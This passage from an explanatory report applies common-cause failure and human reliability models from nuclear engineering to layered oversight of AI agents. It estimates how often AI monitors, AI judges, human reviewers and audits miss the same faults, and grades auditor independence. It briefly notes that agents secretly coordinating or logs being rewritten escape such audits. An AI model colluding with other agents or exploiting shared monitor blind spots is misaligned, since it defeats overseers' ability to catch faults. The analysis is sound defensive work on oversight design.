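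Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain any pattern of shared failure. They conclude that judging whether models overlap "too much" requires first deciding what overlap to expect and which models to compare. In one large collection of open models, they still found shared failures that their account of difficulty did not explain, and these seemed to follow the models' origins rather than their strengths in particular subjects. Zinner, by contrast, found little match between which models failed together and who developed them. Both findings can be true if models from different companies descend from the same base model or training data.

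Yang had the same problem with agent actions. When Yang used the other AI judges to measure difficulty, difficulty explained 54% of the extra joint misses between two judges, or 62% with escalations counted as misses. Adding the rule layer to the measure lowered these shares to 32% and 48%. Yang concluded that the data could not settle the question.

### Choosing between checkers

An estimate of the joint miss rate does not depend on this dispute. If 5% of realistic faults get past both checkers, the joint miss rate is 5%, whether or not difficulty explains the overlap. Even if the correlation falls to near zero after adjusting for difficulty, it would be a mistake to go back to multiplying the checkers' separate miss rates, because the faults that a real agent produces will still include the hard ones. Zinner similarly distinguishes between describing what happened on the same questions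 and asking how much of it a model of difficulty can explain.

What a company should change depends on why its checkers miss the same faults. Based on Yang and Kohli's evidence, replacing an AI judge with one from another vendor may do little. If the missed faults are hard only for AI models, replacing the judge with a different kind of checker can help a great deal, as the rule layer did on familiar work. If the faults are hard for every kind of checker, the company gains more from improving a checker or making the work easier to check, for example by having the agent submit smaller changes.

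Removing shared parts has a limited effect for the same reason. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading auditors by how many components they share with the system they audit, but points out that reviewers with no component in common will still miss the same hard cases. In the code example, using a model from another family for the audit would remove one coupling factor from the inventory but would not justify the product rule.

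A company can compare candidate checkers by how many of the faults missed by its existing stack each one catches. Suppose, with invented figures, that two AI judges jointly miss 50 of 1,000 known faults. A third judge misses only 8% of all the faults but catches just 10 of those 50. A program that checks code against fixed rules misses 60% of all the faults but catches 25 of the 50. Adding the third judge would lower the joint miss rate from 5% to 4%, while adding the program would lower it to 2.5%, so the program is the better addition even though it misses far more faults by itself. The company would also have to count each candidate's false alarms, since any layer can raise one and each takes up some of a reviewer's attention.

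The 25 remaining faults deserve a close look. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers groups of up to 67 models, points out that if every model is wrong on a question, no method of choosing among their answers can be right. Likewise, no method of choosing among the layers' verdicts can catch a fault that every layer passed. If an engineer working without time pressure or a summary can find most of the 25, the automated checkers share a blind spot, and the company knows what kind of fault a new layer should be able to catch. If the engineer can't find them either, they are probably just hard to find.

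Adding rules or examples for those particular faults will improve the stack, but those faults can then no longer be used to test it. Popov and Littlewood warn that some kinds of testing make each version more reliable but the versions less diverse. If a company corrects all its checkers on the same known faults, they will all catch those faults, but what they still miss may overlap more than before. The company needs new faults to find out whether it does.

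## Calculating joint failure from shared causes

Counting the faults that every layer misses is the most direct way to find the joint miss rate, but it requires a large set of known faults. If a stack lets through one fault in a thousand, a test with 500 known faults will probably show no joint misses. Tests that include human reviewers are slower, so they tend to be smaller. An estimator therefore often has to calculate the joint miss rate from each layer's own miss rate and an assumption about what the layers share. The result depends heavily on whether a shared cause defeats every layer outright or only raises each layer's miss rate.

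### A cause that defeats every layer

The nuclear engineer Karl Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975. The model divides each layer's misses into independent ones and ones from a common cause that affects all the layers at once. The beta factor, β, is the share of a layer's misses that come from the common cause. Rausand and Lundteigen call it perhaps the most widely used model of common-cause failure across industries in their reliability engineering lecture slides, *Chapter 10. Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*.

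In the code example, each layer misses 10% of faults. Suppose that β is 0.1 (an invented value). The common cause then defeats all three layers on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%, of faults. That accounts for one percentage point of each layer's 10%. The other nine points fall on the remaining 99% of faults, so each layer's miss rate on those is 0.09 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.091. The joint miss rate is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.0107

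The product rule gives 0.001. With 2,000 faults a year, about 21 get past every layer instead of two.

For any number of layers n, let c be the share of faults on which the common cause strikes, and r each layer's miss rate on the rest. Then

joint miss rate = c + (1 − c) × rⁿ

Only the second term shrinks as n grows:

| Layers | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
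| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0182 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0100 |

Adding more layers of the same kind cannot bring the joint failure rate below 0.01, because the common cause makes them fail too. In terms of the chain rule, the reviewer misses 18% of the faults that the monitor missed, and the audit misses 59% of the faults that both of them missed. A fourth layer would miss 94% of the remaining faults, because nearly all of them would be ones that the common cause hides from every layer.

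Adding a layer that the common cause does not affect lowers the joint miss rate much more than adding another layer of the original kind. If a fourth check misses half of all faults, independently of the other three, the joint miss rate falls to 0.5 × 0.0107 ≈ 0.0054. A hundred more layers of the original kind could not lower it that far.

The model works best when the layers have similar miss rates. For layers that differ, Rausand and Lundteigen describe using the geometric mean of their rates, but warn that the result may be unrealistic if the rates are far apart. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of faults, a reviewer 30% and an audit 82%. The geometric mean is about 13.5%, so a beta factor of 0.1 puts the common-cause misses at 1.35% of faults. This is impossible because the monitor misses only 1% in total. For such a stack, the estimator should set c directly, no higher than the best layer's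 miss rate.

### Causes that reach only some of the layers

The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause always disables every layer. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that a common cause often disables only some components, so the model can be too pessimistic.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a more detailed model, the alpha-factor model, which has a separate parameter for each number of components that fail together (*Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure*, 2018). With three components, α₁ is the fraction of failure events that involve one of them, α₂ the fraction that involve two, and α₃ the fraction that involve all three. For equipment that operators test in rotation, these are also the fractions of each component's failure probability that come from failing alone, with one other component, and with both others.

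Suppose that 90% of each layer's misses are its own, 7% come from a cause that also defeats one other layer, and 3% from a cause that defeats all three. As before, a tenth of the misses have a shared cause. With a 10% miss rate, a fault can get past the stack in three main ways:

| How all three layers miss | Calculation | Share of faults |
|---|---|---|
| One cause defeats all of them | 0.03 × 0.1 | 0.0030 |
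| One cause defeats a pair, and the remaining layer misses by itself | 3 × 0.0035 × 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| Each misses by itself | 0.09³ | 0.0007 |

The 0.0035 is half of 0.007 because each layer has two possible partners. The total is about 0.0047, less than half the beta-factor result. The alpha factors account for shared causes that leave one layer working, but the estimator needs to know how often that happens.

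A Norwegian method called PDS makes a similar correction by expert judgement. Its 2013 version, as Rausand and Lundteigen describe it, starts with the common-cause term for two components. If one working component is enough, the method multiplies that term by 0.5 for three components, 0.3 for four and 0.15 for six. If the two-component term is 0.01, the term for a stack of six layers would be 0.0015. On this view, each added layer still helps, but by less than the one before.

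Neither the beta-factor model nor the alpha-factor model records which layers have something in common. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, deal with this by placing a component in several groups, each with its own beta factor. This suits the inventory of coupling factors, where some rows affect all three layers and others only two. Suppose that causes reaching all three layers account for 5% of each layer's misses, and causes reaching only the monitor and the audit account for another 10% of theirs. Then

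0.005 + 0.01 × 0.095 + 0.085 × 0.095 × 0.085 ≈ 0.0066

The middle term is small because the reviewer still catches most of the faults that the monitor and the audit miss together. If the estimator had put all the layers in one group with a beta factor of 0.15, the result would have been about 0.016. But the lower figure is right only if the reviewer is outside the smaller group, and an engineer who relies on a summary from the same model family may belong inside it.

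### Where engineers get their values

Nuclear engineers have decades of failure data. *Common Cause Failure Data and Alpha Factor Modeling* (Schroeder, 2015) describes how Idaho National Laboratory searches plants' event reports and failure records for possible common-cause events. The laboratory then estimates common-cause failure (CCF) parameters for the NRC. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives values based on data up to 2020.

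Even these values are averages over many causes. The NRC acknowledges that a figure drawn from all past failures may be too high or too low for a particular cause, such as poor maintenance. Engineers have tried to include the causes in the calculation. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026) examine this approach in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*.

People using the averages can also disagree about what counts as shared. At one plant, an emergency diesel generator failed a monthly test because paint had stuck parts of its fuel system together. The NRC does not treat the failure as independent, even though nobody had recently painted the other generator. It defines the cause as the plant's failure to check that equipment still worked after maintenance, and the same lapse could have disabled the other generator in some other way. A successful test of the second generator does not change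 the calculation.

Once one of two components has failed from such a cause, the NRC estimates the chance that the other would have failed too as α₁ × Q + α₂, where Q is a component's ordinary failure probability. With Q = 0.1, α₁ = 0.9 and α₂ = 0.1, the estimate is 0.19 instead of 0.1. The same reasoning applies if a monitor misses a fault because nobody tested the monitor after an update. The audit's model may not have had that update, but if nobody tests it after its own updates, the two layers share a cause.

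Engineers without failure data estimate the beta factor by scoring the system against a checklist. In Humphreys's 1987 checklist, they grade eight features, including physical separation, similarity of design, procedures and training. The beta factor ranges from 0.30 for a system with the worst grade on every feature to about 0.001 for one with the best. The checklist in the international safety standard IEC 61508 has 37 questions and gives values from 0.005 to 0.05 for the logic units that process signals, and from 0.01 to 0.1 for sensors and for the devices that carry out the safety action. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous, that nobody has explained the scores, and that fixing one or two weaknesses may leave the beta factor unchanged.

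Shorthill and colleagues adapted Humphreys' checklist for software, which has far fewer recorded failures than hardware. They gave more weight to diversity and human interaction, and widened the possible range of the beta factor to 0.001–0.999. Redundant controllers that run identical software contain the same defects, so most of their software failures could well be shared. Two AI checkers built on one model are in a similar position, so a beta factor of 0.01 taken from hardware would be hard to justify for them.

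### A condition that weakens every layer

A deadline makes a reviewer more likely to miss a fault but doesn't guarantee a miss, as a missing log entry does for a monitor that relies on it. The shared-conditions model represents effects like the deadline's by giving each layer a different miss rate in each condition and treating the layers as independent within a condition.

The deadline weeks from the opening example fit this model. Each layer averages a 10% miss rate, with 5% in ordinary weeks and 55% in deadline weeks, when a tenth of the faults arise. For n layers,

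joint miss rate = 0.9 × 0.05ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.55ⁿ

With three layers, the joint miss rate is about 0.0168, nearly all of it from the deadline weeks. The estimate therefore depends mainly on how common those weeks are and how often each layer misses during them. If each layer's miss rate in those weeks were 45%, the joint rate would fall to about 0.009.

In this model, the joint miss rate keeps falling toward zero as layers are added, because each new layer catches 45% of the faults that reach it even in a deadline week. The beta-factor model is the special case in which all layers miss every fault in the bad condition.

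Engineers use a similar model, which Rausand and Lundteigen call the binomial failure rate model. Shocks arrive at random, and each component exposed to a shock fails with some probability, independently of the others. In their example that probability is 0.2, so a shock disables all three components with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. The frequency of shocks is hard to estimate because someone has to record even those that did no damage. Deadlines are easier for a company to count, because its calendar lists the weeks they fell in whether or not anything went wrong.

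A real stack may have a blind spot and deadlines at once. Suppose that 1% of faults, in any week, are of a kind that no layer can recognise, and that each layer's total miss rate is still 5% in ordinary weeks and 55% in deadline weeks. On the remaining 99% of faults, each layer then misses about 4% in an ordinary week and 54.5% in a deadline week. The joint miss rate is

0.01 + 0.99 × (0.9 × 0.04³ + 0.1 × 0.545³) ≈ 0.026

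With ten layers it would be about 0.0102. Extra layers remove most of the risk from deadlines and none of the risk from the blind spot.

### The same correlation with a different joint risk

Testing every pair of layers does not determine the joint miss rate of the whole stack. The two models show how much that rate can still vary.

In the deadline example, the share of faults that two layers both miss is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 0.0325. If the layers failed independently, it would be 0.01, so phi is (0.0325 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09 = 0.25. A common shock, meaning a cause that defeats every layer at once, can produce the same figures. If the shock strikes on 2.7% of faults and each layer independently misses 7.5% of the others, each layer again misses 10% overall, any two layers both miss 0.0325, and phi is again 0.25. In the beta-factor model, β for this stack is 0.27.

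| Layers | Common shock | Shared conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.0325 | 0.0325 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 0.027 | 0.0050 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.00025 |

Testing layers singly or in pairs gives the same results for both stacks. Their joint miss rates differ by a factor of about 1.6 with three layers and more than 100 with ten. If 2,000 faults occur each year, the ten-layer common-shock stack lets through 54 a year, while the other lets through about one every two years.

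The ten-layer figure for shared conditions is too optimistic to use for planning, because ten checks in a deadline week would compete for the same people's hours, pushing their miss rates above 55%. The difference between a common shock and shared conditions already matters at three layers, and a company can test for it. Among 1,000 known faults, all three layers would miss about 27 under a common shock and 17 under shared conditions. Chance alone typically moves such counts by four or five, so a company would want several thousand faults to tell the two apart with confidence.

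The effective number of reviewers has the same limitation. This is the formula that reduced nine judges to about two votes. It comes from asking how much the share of reviewers who miss a fault varies from one fault to the next. For n reviewers with miss rate p and pairwise correlation φ, the variance of that share is

p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)φ) ÷ n

If each of n layers fails with probability p, and the failures of any two layers have correlation φ, the variance of the fraction of layers that fail is p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)φ) ÷ n. For m independent layers with the same p, the variance is p(1 − p) ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)φ). By this measure, with φ = 0.25, three layers are equivalent to 2 independent ones, ten are equivalent to about 3.1, and no number of layers is equivalent to more than 4.

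These values are the same for both stacks in the table, so you can't tell from them which stack is safer. They also don't belong in the product rule, because they describe majority votes. Treating ten layers as 3.1 independent ones would give a joint miss rate of 0.1 to the power 3.1, or about 0.0008. That is over 30 times too low for the common shock and about three times too high for the shared conditions.

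Kohli's panel provides a rough test of which model fits AI judges. On average, a judge was wrong on 32.5% of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and the average phi was 0.391. Under a common shock with those figures, all nine judges would be wrong on about 158 pairs. If difficulty instead varied smoothly from pair to pair, following a beta distribution (unrelated to the beta factor), they would all be wrong on about 47. The actual number was 51. A gradual spread of difficulty therefore fits this panel far better than a single cause that makes every judge wrong, although some of the 51 may still be pairs that every such judge would get wrong.

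### Grading an auditor's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander use the common-shock model to argue that auditors of AI agents should report their degree of independence instead of just claiming to be independent. They grade three things from 0 to 3: who controls the auditor (the principal), what technical parts the auditor shares with the audited system (the substrate), and who could have altered the records (the evidence).

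| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | A different model version, with shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | A different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records with an outside witness, so that later changes show |
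| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, and fixed-rule checks that anyone can repeat | Records from protected hardware, so that fabrication shows too |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. The audit in the code example would get at most 1, because the platform team belongs to the same company and reads ordinary logs. If the audit's model is the same version as the agent's and shares the rest of the agent's set-up, the grade is 0.

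Ghanem and Al-Bander connect the substrate grade to a miss rate by giving each shared part its own probability of making both the agent and its auditor miss a fault. If a shared model causes a joint miss on 3% of faults and shared logs cause one on 1%, and the two act independently, at least one of them causes a joint miss on 1 − 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 4% of faults. This conveniently turns rows of an inventory into a value for c, but Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities for individual parts, and that the combined figure is too high when two parts fail through the same mechanism.

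They estimate one beta factor from evidence. They round Kohli's result to two effective votes out of nine, which implies a phi of about 0.44. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults, the common-shock model then implies that a common cause makes all of them miss the same 4.6% of faults. That is 46% of each reviewer's misses, a beta factor of 0.46. IEC 61508 gives a range of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for diverse programmable electronics, so they conclude that using models from different vendors leaves far more shared failure than engineers would accept.

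The gap is probably smaller than that comparison suggests. Sensors are arguably closer to a monitor than logic units are, and their range goes up to 0.1. The 0.46 is also the highest value the pairwise figures allow, as Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge, crediting Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations. With the same miss rate and correlation, three reviewers would jointly miss 4.65% of faults under a common shock, but 3.20% if difficulty varied smoothly. For nine reviewers, the figures are 4.64% and 0.94%.

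Kohli's own counts also suggest a lower value. The average judge was wrong on about 325 pairs, and all nine were wrong on 51, so at most 16% of an average judge's errors can have come from a cause that made the whole panel wrong. A value of 0.16 would still be above the range for electronics. But the judges were classifying sentences and were wrong far more than 10% of the time, so neither 0.16 nor 0.46 is a measured beta factor for auditors.

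### The modelled internal audit

Ghanem and Al-Bander then calculate how well various audits would work. In one, a company's internal audit team has a second agent from the same model family re-check the first agent's work using the provider's logs. This audit would find 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed and that left a trace in the logs.

If each agent misses 10% of faults and the beta factor is 0.9, both agents miss 9.01% of all faults. The second agent therefore misses 90.1% of the faults the first one missed and catches 9.9%. The team reports a caught fault with probability 0.6, so it reports about 5.9% of the faults the first agent missed (0.6 × 9.9%).

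Ghanem and Al-Bander say that they chose all three inputs themselves. Varying the beta factor from 0.80 to 0.95 and the reporting probability from 0.4 to 0.8 gives results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model includes people only as the ones who report, so it leaves out anything the human auditors find themselves. The result therefore estimates what a closely related second agent adds, and an audit team that does its own testing could do much better.

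The audit also misses every fault in two other classes, those where an operator rewrites the logs afterwards and those where two agents secretly coordinate. This follows from the assumption that such faults leave no evidence in logs that someone can alter, so it holds whatever the beta factor is.

Comparing audits within the model is more informative than any single percentage. If the company hires an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family and tamper-evident records, the audit surfaces 8.9% of faults in its worst class. If the company keeps its internal team but gives it tamper-evident records and checkers that share nothing with the agent, the audit surfaces 51.6%. Changing the technology thus surfaces about six times as many of these faults as changing who employs the auditors. The size of that advantage depends on another chosen value, a beta factor of 0.05 for the best substrate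 grade. If the fixed-rule checks help only with the faults they were written for, the 51.6% falls to 30.6%, still well above the outside firm's 8.9%.

The overall grade can hide such differences. Across all 64 combinations of grades, those with an overall grade of 1 surface from 0% to 51.6% of faults in their worst class. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades. They defend the lowest grade as a summary because averaging the three overstated the protection in 92% of combinations, compared with 27% for the lowest grade.

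At least one text version of Ghanem and Al-Bander's paper omits the square root from the equation for two reviewers, so anyone who reuses the equation should check it against the correct form, given earlier with the definition of phi. Without the root, two reviewers who each miss 10% of faults and always miss the same ones would have a joint miss rate of 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.018, when the correct rate is 0.1. The paper's results agree with the correct form. At a phi of 0.4375, the correct form gives 0.0494, matching the reported 4.94%, while the version without the root gives 0.0135.

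They also describe how researchers could replace the chosen values with measured ones. Researchers would plant faults in the work of test agents, have auditors at each substrate grade look for them, and estimate a beta factor for each type of fault. Each panel would need at least three auditors, because with only two, a common shock and variation in difficulty produce the same counts.

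## Calculating what happens when degradation mechanisms interact

The shared-conditions model had a single bad condition, the deadline week. A reviewer in such a week may have both too little time and too narrow a question. The joint miss rate then depends on how often the two conditions occur together and on whether each makes the other more harmful. People often confuse these two factors. A release date might cause short reviews and narrow summaries at the same time, even if their effects only add up. The two conditions might also rarely coincide but, when they do, cause far more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

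### Two conditions and four estimates

As an invented example, suppose a reviewer misses 5% of faults in good conditions and 15% when either the question is narrow or the time is short, but not both. If the effects add, each condition raises the miss rate by ten percentage points, so the reviewer misses 25% when both hold. If they multiply, each condition triples the miss rate, so the reviewer misses 45%. Each condition holds 20% of the time. A second layer has the same miss rates and faces the same conditions at the same time, but the layers don't otherwise affect each other.

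If the two conditions occur independently, neither holds 64% of the time, exactly one holds 32% of the time, and both hold 4% of the time. With adding effects, the joint miss rate is

0.64 × 0.05² + 0.32 × 0.15² + 0.04 × 0.25² = 0.0113

If the conditions always occur together, both hold 20% of the time and neither holds the rest of the time:

0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.25² = 0.0145

Replacing 0.25 with 0.45 gives the results for multiplying effects.

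| Effects | Conditions | Each layer's average miss rate | Joint miss rate | Joint misses per 2,000 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | Independent | 9% | 0.0113 | 23 |
| Add | Always together | 9% | 0.0145 | 29 |
| Multiply | Independent | 9.8% | 0.0169 | 34 |
| Multiply | Always together | 13% | 0.0425 | 85 |

A company that tested both layers only in good conditions would calculate a joint miss rate of 0.05² = 0.0025, or five joint misses. This estimate is too low by a factor of 4.5 to 17.

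In the first two rows, each layer misses 9% of faults on average. We therefore could not tell from these averages, even if we measured them perfectly, whether the conditions coincide. The joint miss rate is more than a quarter higher if they do. Squaring the 9% gives an estimate of the joint miss rate of 0.0081, which is too low in both cases.

Coincidence matters much more if the effects multiply, because it then raises the joint miss rate two and a half times. It is also easier to measure than how the effects combine. The company can use its release calendar and review records to count how often short reviews had narrow briefs. To find out whether the effects add or multiply, it would need an experiment with four groups of reviews: one with neither condition, one with each alone, and one with both. If the company could keep the two conditions from coinciding without making either rarer,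 the joint miss rate would be 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.0105 whichever way the effects combine.

### Attention as a third factor

Now suppose that thin attention, caused by a long run of routine approvals, also raises the miss rate from 5% to 15% by itself. With all three conditions present, adding the increases gives 5% + 10% + 10% + 10% = 35%. Multiplying gives 5% × 3 × 3 × 3 = 135%, which is impossible.

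A miss rate can't exceed 100%, so a condition can't keep tripling it once it is high. An estimator can cap the result at 100%, or can multiply the odds of a miss (the chance of missing a fault divided by the chance of catching it), which never produces a rate above 100%. Raising the miss rate from 5% to 15% multiplies the odds by about 3.35. In the table below, each condition again holds 20% of the time.

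| | Effects add | Odds multiply | Rates multiply, capped at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate with two conditions | 25% | 37% | 45% |
| Miss rate with all three | 35% | 66% | 100% |
| Joint miss rate, conditions independent | 0.017 | 0.027 | 0.037 |
| Joint miss rate, all three always together | 0.027 | 0.090 | 0.202 |

With two conditions that always coincide, the choice between adding and multiplying changed the joint miss rate by a factor of about three. With three, the factor is more than seven.

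Attention also overlaps with time, so it is easy to count the same effect twice. If engineers skim because they have only five minutes, a miss rate measured in five-minute reviews already includes the effect of skimming. Attention belongs in the calculation as a separate factor only if it varies while time stays the same, as when an engineer spends ten minutes on every change but reads the fortieth less carefully than the first.

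### Whether such factors add or multiply

For decades, nuclear safety analysts have had to choose between adding and multiplying the effects of conditions that influence human error. In human reliability analysis, they start from the probability that someone will get a task wrong and adjust it for "performance influencing factors" such as stress, poor procedures or lack of time. In *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, written for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023) reviewed the main methods and interviewed eight people who had developed or studied them.

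Most of the methods multiply the effects of different factors. SPAR-H does this with eight factors, and HEART has 38 conditions with multipliers from 1.02 to 17. A third method, SLIM, also multiplies the error probability, although Baweja and colleagues describe it as an exception because it adds up weighted ratings. The total of those ratings determines the logarithm of the probability, so adding to the total multiplies the probability.

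The interviewees gave no strong mathematical reason for multiplying. They said it was largely a convention inherited from an older method, and that it tended to give higher and therefore more cautious estimates. Studies that combined stresses such as heat and noise, however, generally found that the effects were additive, and very rarely found more harm than the sum of the separate effects. HEART's developer knew of no consistent evidence that combined factors do more harm than their sum, and mentioned a case in which noise partly offsets the effects of lost sleep. But a developer of NARA, a version of HEART for nuclear plants, had seen some data in which several factors together did more harm than adding would predict.

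All but one of the interviewees thought that the factors depend on one another. Baweja and colleagues suggest that adding suits independent factors and that multiplying may suit dependent ones. This conflates two kinds of independence. Factors can be independent in how often they occur or in how much harm they do, and all four combinations are possible in the example above. One developer said that training and novelty are linked, which concerns how often they occur together. Another said that some factors worsen the impact of others, which concerns harm, and only dependence in harm affects whether to add or multiply.

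The Commission's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, does some of each. It has 17 "modifier" factors, including time pressure and distraction, and it adds their effects. If the base error rate is 5% and two modifiers would each triple it, the method gives

0.05 × (1 + (3 − 1) + (3 − 1)) = 0.25

This matches the adding case. The base rate itself depends on three other factors: how complete and reliable the information is, how complex the task is, and how familiar the situation is. The method multiplies the base rate by the combined modifiers. A narrow summary is arguably a case of incomplete information. If it raises the base rate to 15%, a time limit that triples the rate brings it to 45%, and adding thin attention brings it to 0.15 × 5 = 75%. On this reading, the effects of time and attention add to each other, and the effect of scope multiplies their combined effect.

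IDHEAS-ECA can also produce impossible error probabilities. When Baweja and colleagues applied the three most severe modifiers to thousands of scenarios, between 2% and 86% of the results exceeded 100%, depending on the kind of mental task. Those figures come from their appendix, and their main text gives a lower range of about 1% to nearly 50%. They recommend an S-shaped correction that keeps the results below 100% without changing their order.

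For AI oversight, adding the effects is better supported as a central estimate, and multiplying them is a reasonable worse case. The support is indirect because few of the studies resemble a review of code or alerts. In the luggage-screening experiment, which is closer, people searched unexpected places less well only when they were short of time. An estimator who wants more human data could start with Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*. *IDHEAS-DATA* sorts published results into 27 tables, including one for combined effects and one for dependency between tasks.

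### Error contexts and the trouble with failure reports

In *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, Groth (2009) looked for harmful combinations of factors in records of 158 human errors at nuclear plants. For each error, the data included which factors had been inadequate. Groth used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of variables that vary together, and identified four "error contexts".

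The most important combination was poor training, poor teamwork, heavy workload and a complex situation. Another combined a poor attitude and a poor organisational culture with adequate knowledge, which suggests experienced staff taking shortcuts. In one event, a shift supervisor relied on memory for the rules on notifying the regulator instead of checking the procedure. Of the remaining two combinations, one linked complexity with workload and attitude, and the other linked complexity with inadequate resources, such as procedures and tools.

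Groth interprets each context as contributing more to errors than its factors would if they acted alone. The data can't establish this, because they contain only errors. Factors may appear together in error reports because they often occur together at work, including when nothing goes wrong.

In the two-condition example, an analyst who looks for correlations in a file of failures would find the weaker interaction and overlook the stronger one. Suppose that narrow scope and short time occur independently and that their effects multiply. Among the faults that one reviewer misses, scope was narrow in 43% of cases whether or not time was short. The two conditions look unrelated, although each triples the harm of the other. If their effects only add but the conditions always occur together, they are perfectly correlated in the file.

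To measure an interaction, we also need to know the conditions under which people succeeded. Groth gives a formula, based on Bayes' theorem, that converts the frequency of a context among errors into the probability of error in that context. The formula also requires the context's frequency among non-errors, but the database had too little detail on non-errors. Groth also warns against using the models to make definitive statements about how the factors are related, because the data were few and had large gaps.

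Companies that study only their AI incidents will have the same problem. To avoid it, they would need to record the time limit, brief and queue length for reviews that caught faults as well as those that missed them.

### THERP's five levels of dependence

The four estimates above leave out any direct influence of one layer on the next, such as a reviewer's trust in the monitor's verdict. The usual way to quantify this influence comes from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), an older method that is also the source of the multiplication used in other methods. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) defines five levels of dependence between one human task and the next.

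Let k be the miss rate of a checker working alone. The formulas give its miss rate on faults that the previous checker missed, which is P(B given A) in the chain rule.

| Dependence | Formula | If k is 10% | If k is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) ÷ 20 | 0.145 | 0.060 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) ÷ 7 | 0.229 | 0.151 |
| High | (1 + k) ÷ 2 | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

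The formulas move the miss rate 5% of the way from k to 1 for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high. If the first checker also misses 10% of faults, the joint miss rate is 0.01 with zero dependence, 0.0145 with low, 0.0229 with moderate, 0.055 with high and 0.1 with complete dependence.

The last column shows how little a better second checker helps when dependence is high. Replacing a checker who misses 10% when working alone with one who misses 1% cuts joint misses by 90% under zero dependence but by only 8% under high dependence.

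If two layers have the same miss rate, the distance from k to 1 also equals phi, the correlation between their misses, so measured results can be placed on the scale. The two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, and both missed the same 5.2%, come out at about 43%, just short of high dependence.

Swain and Guttmann chose the levels by judgement, to give believable answers. They rejected a version that put low dependence a quarter of the way to 1, because two tasks that each fail 1% of the time would then fail together about 25 times as often as independent ones. They thought this was too large a jump from zero dependence. Their guidance on choosing a level is also qualitative. Dependence rises when two tasks are close in time, place or function, and when the people doing them have similar training and status. They advise analysts who hesitate between two levels to use the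 higher one.

If a worker and a checker have equal error rates and no dependence, their joint error rate is the square of the individual rate. The handbook calls this situation "most unusual" and describes complete dependence between two people as unusual too, though less so.

The right level of dependence can differ between kinds of fault. Someone who adds up a column of figures on a tax return twice from top to bottom is likely to repeat a mistake, so dependence is high. Adding from the bottom up the second time makes it low. After a day's wait, the arithmetic is practically independent, but the person will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way as before. Similarly, auditors who examine code weeks after a review may spot a slip that the reviewer overlooked, but both may misunderstand an unclear specification.

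In THERP, the estimate for a third task depends only on the task immediately before it, a simplification that Swain and Guttmann admit is not entirely valid. It suits the code example badly because the audit comes right after the reviewer but shares its logs and a model family with the monitor, which comes before the reviewer. Swain and Guttmann prefer a direct estimate whenever there are data for one, so the estimator should try to measure the audit's miss rate on faults that both earlier layers missed.

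### Combining shared conditions with direct influence

In an appendix to the handbook, R. G. Easterling gives a single formula that covers both direct influence and shared conditions:

joint miss rate = sum over all conditions of P(condition) × P(A given condition) × P(B given A and condition)

The first two terms and the second layer's own miss rate in each condition account for shared conditions. THERP's dependence levels can supply the rest of the last term. When effects add and the conditions occur independently, the joint miss rate without direct influence was 0.0113. It rises to 0.0152 with low dependence inside every condition, 0.0225 with moderate dependence and 0.0507 with high dependence.

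The estimator has to choose the dependence level for people who are already working in the given condition. Choosing "moderate" because both reviewers are in a hurry, and also including the hurry as a condition, counts the hurry twice. In the four original estimates, shared conditions alone raised the second layer's miss rate on faults the first had missed by 4%, 8%, 8% and 23% of the distance from its average to 1. On THERP's scale, that ranges from roughly low dependence to well above moderate.

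### An attempt to measure the levels

THERP's values have stayed the same for more than four decades, although the handbook recommended revising them as data became available. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, have begun to do so. (This is Taewon Yang, not the researcher who tested rules and AI judges.) They treat the distance from k to 1 as a quantity to measure. If the first task failed w times, and both tasks failed on m of those occasions, then

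degree of dependence = (m ÷ w − k) ÷ (1 − k)

In the earlier invented test, an AI reviewer missed 12% of all faults but 48% of those the monitor missed. The formula gives (0.48 − 0.12) ÷ 0.88 = 0.41, a little below the value for high dependence.

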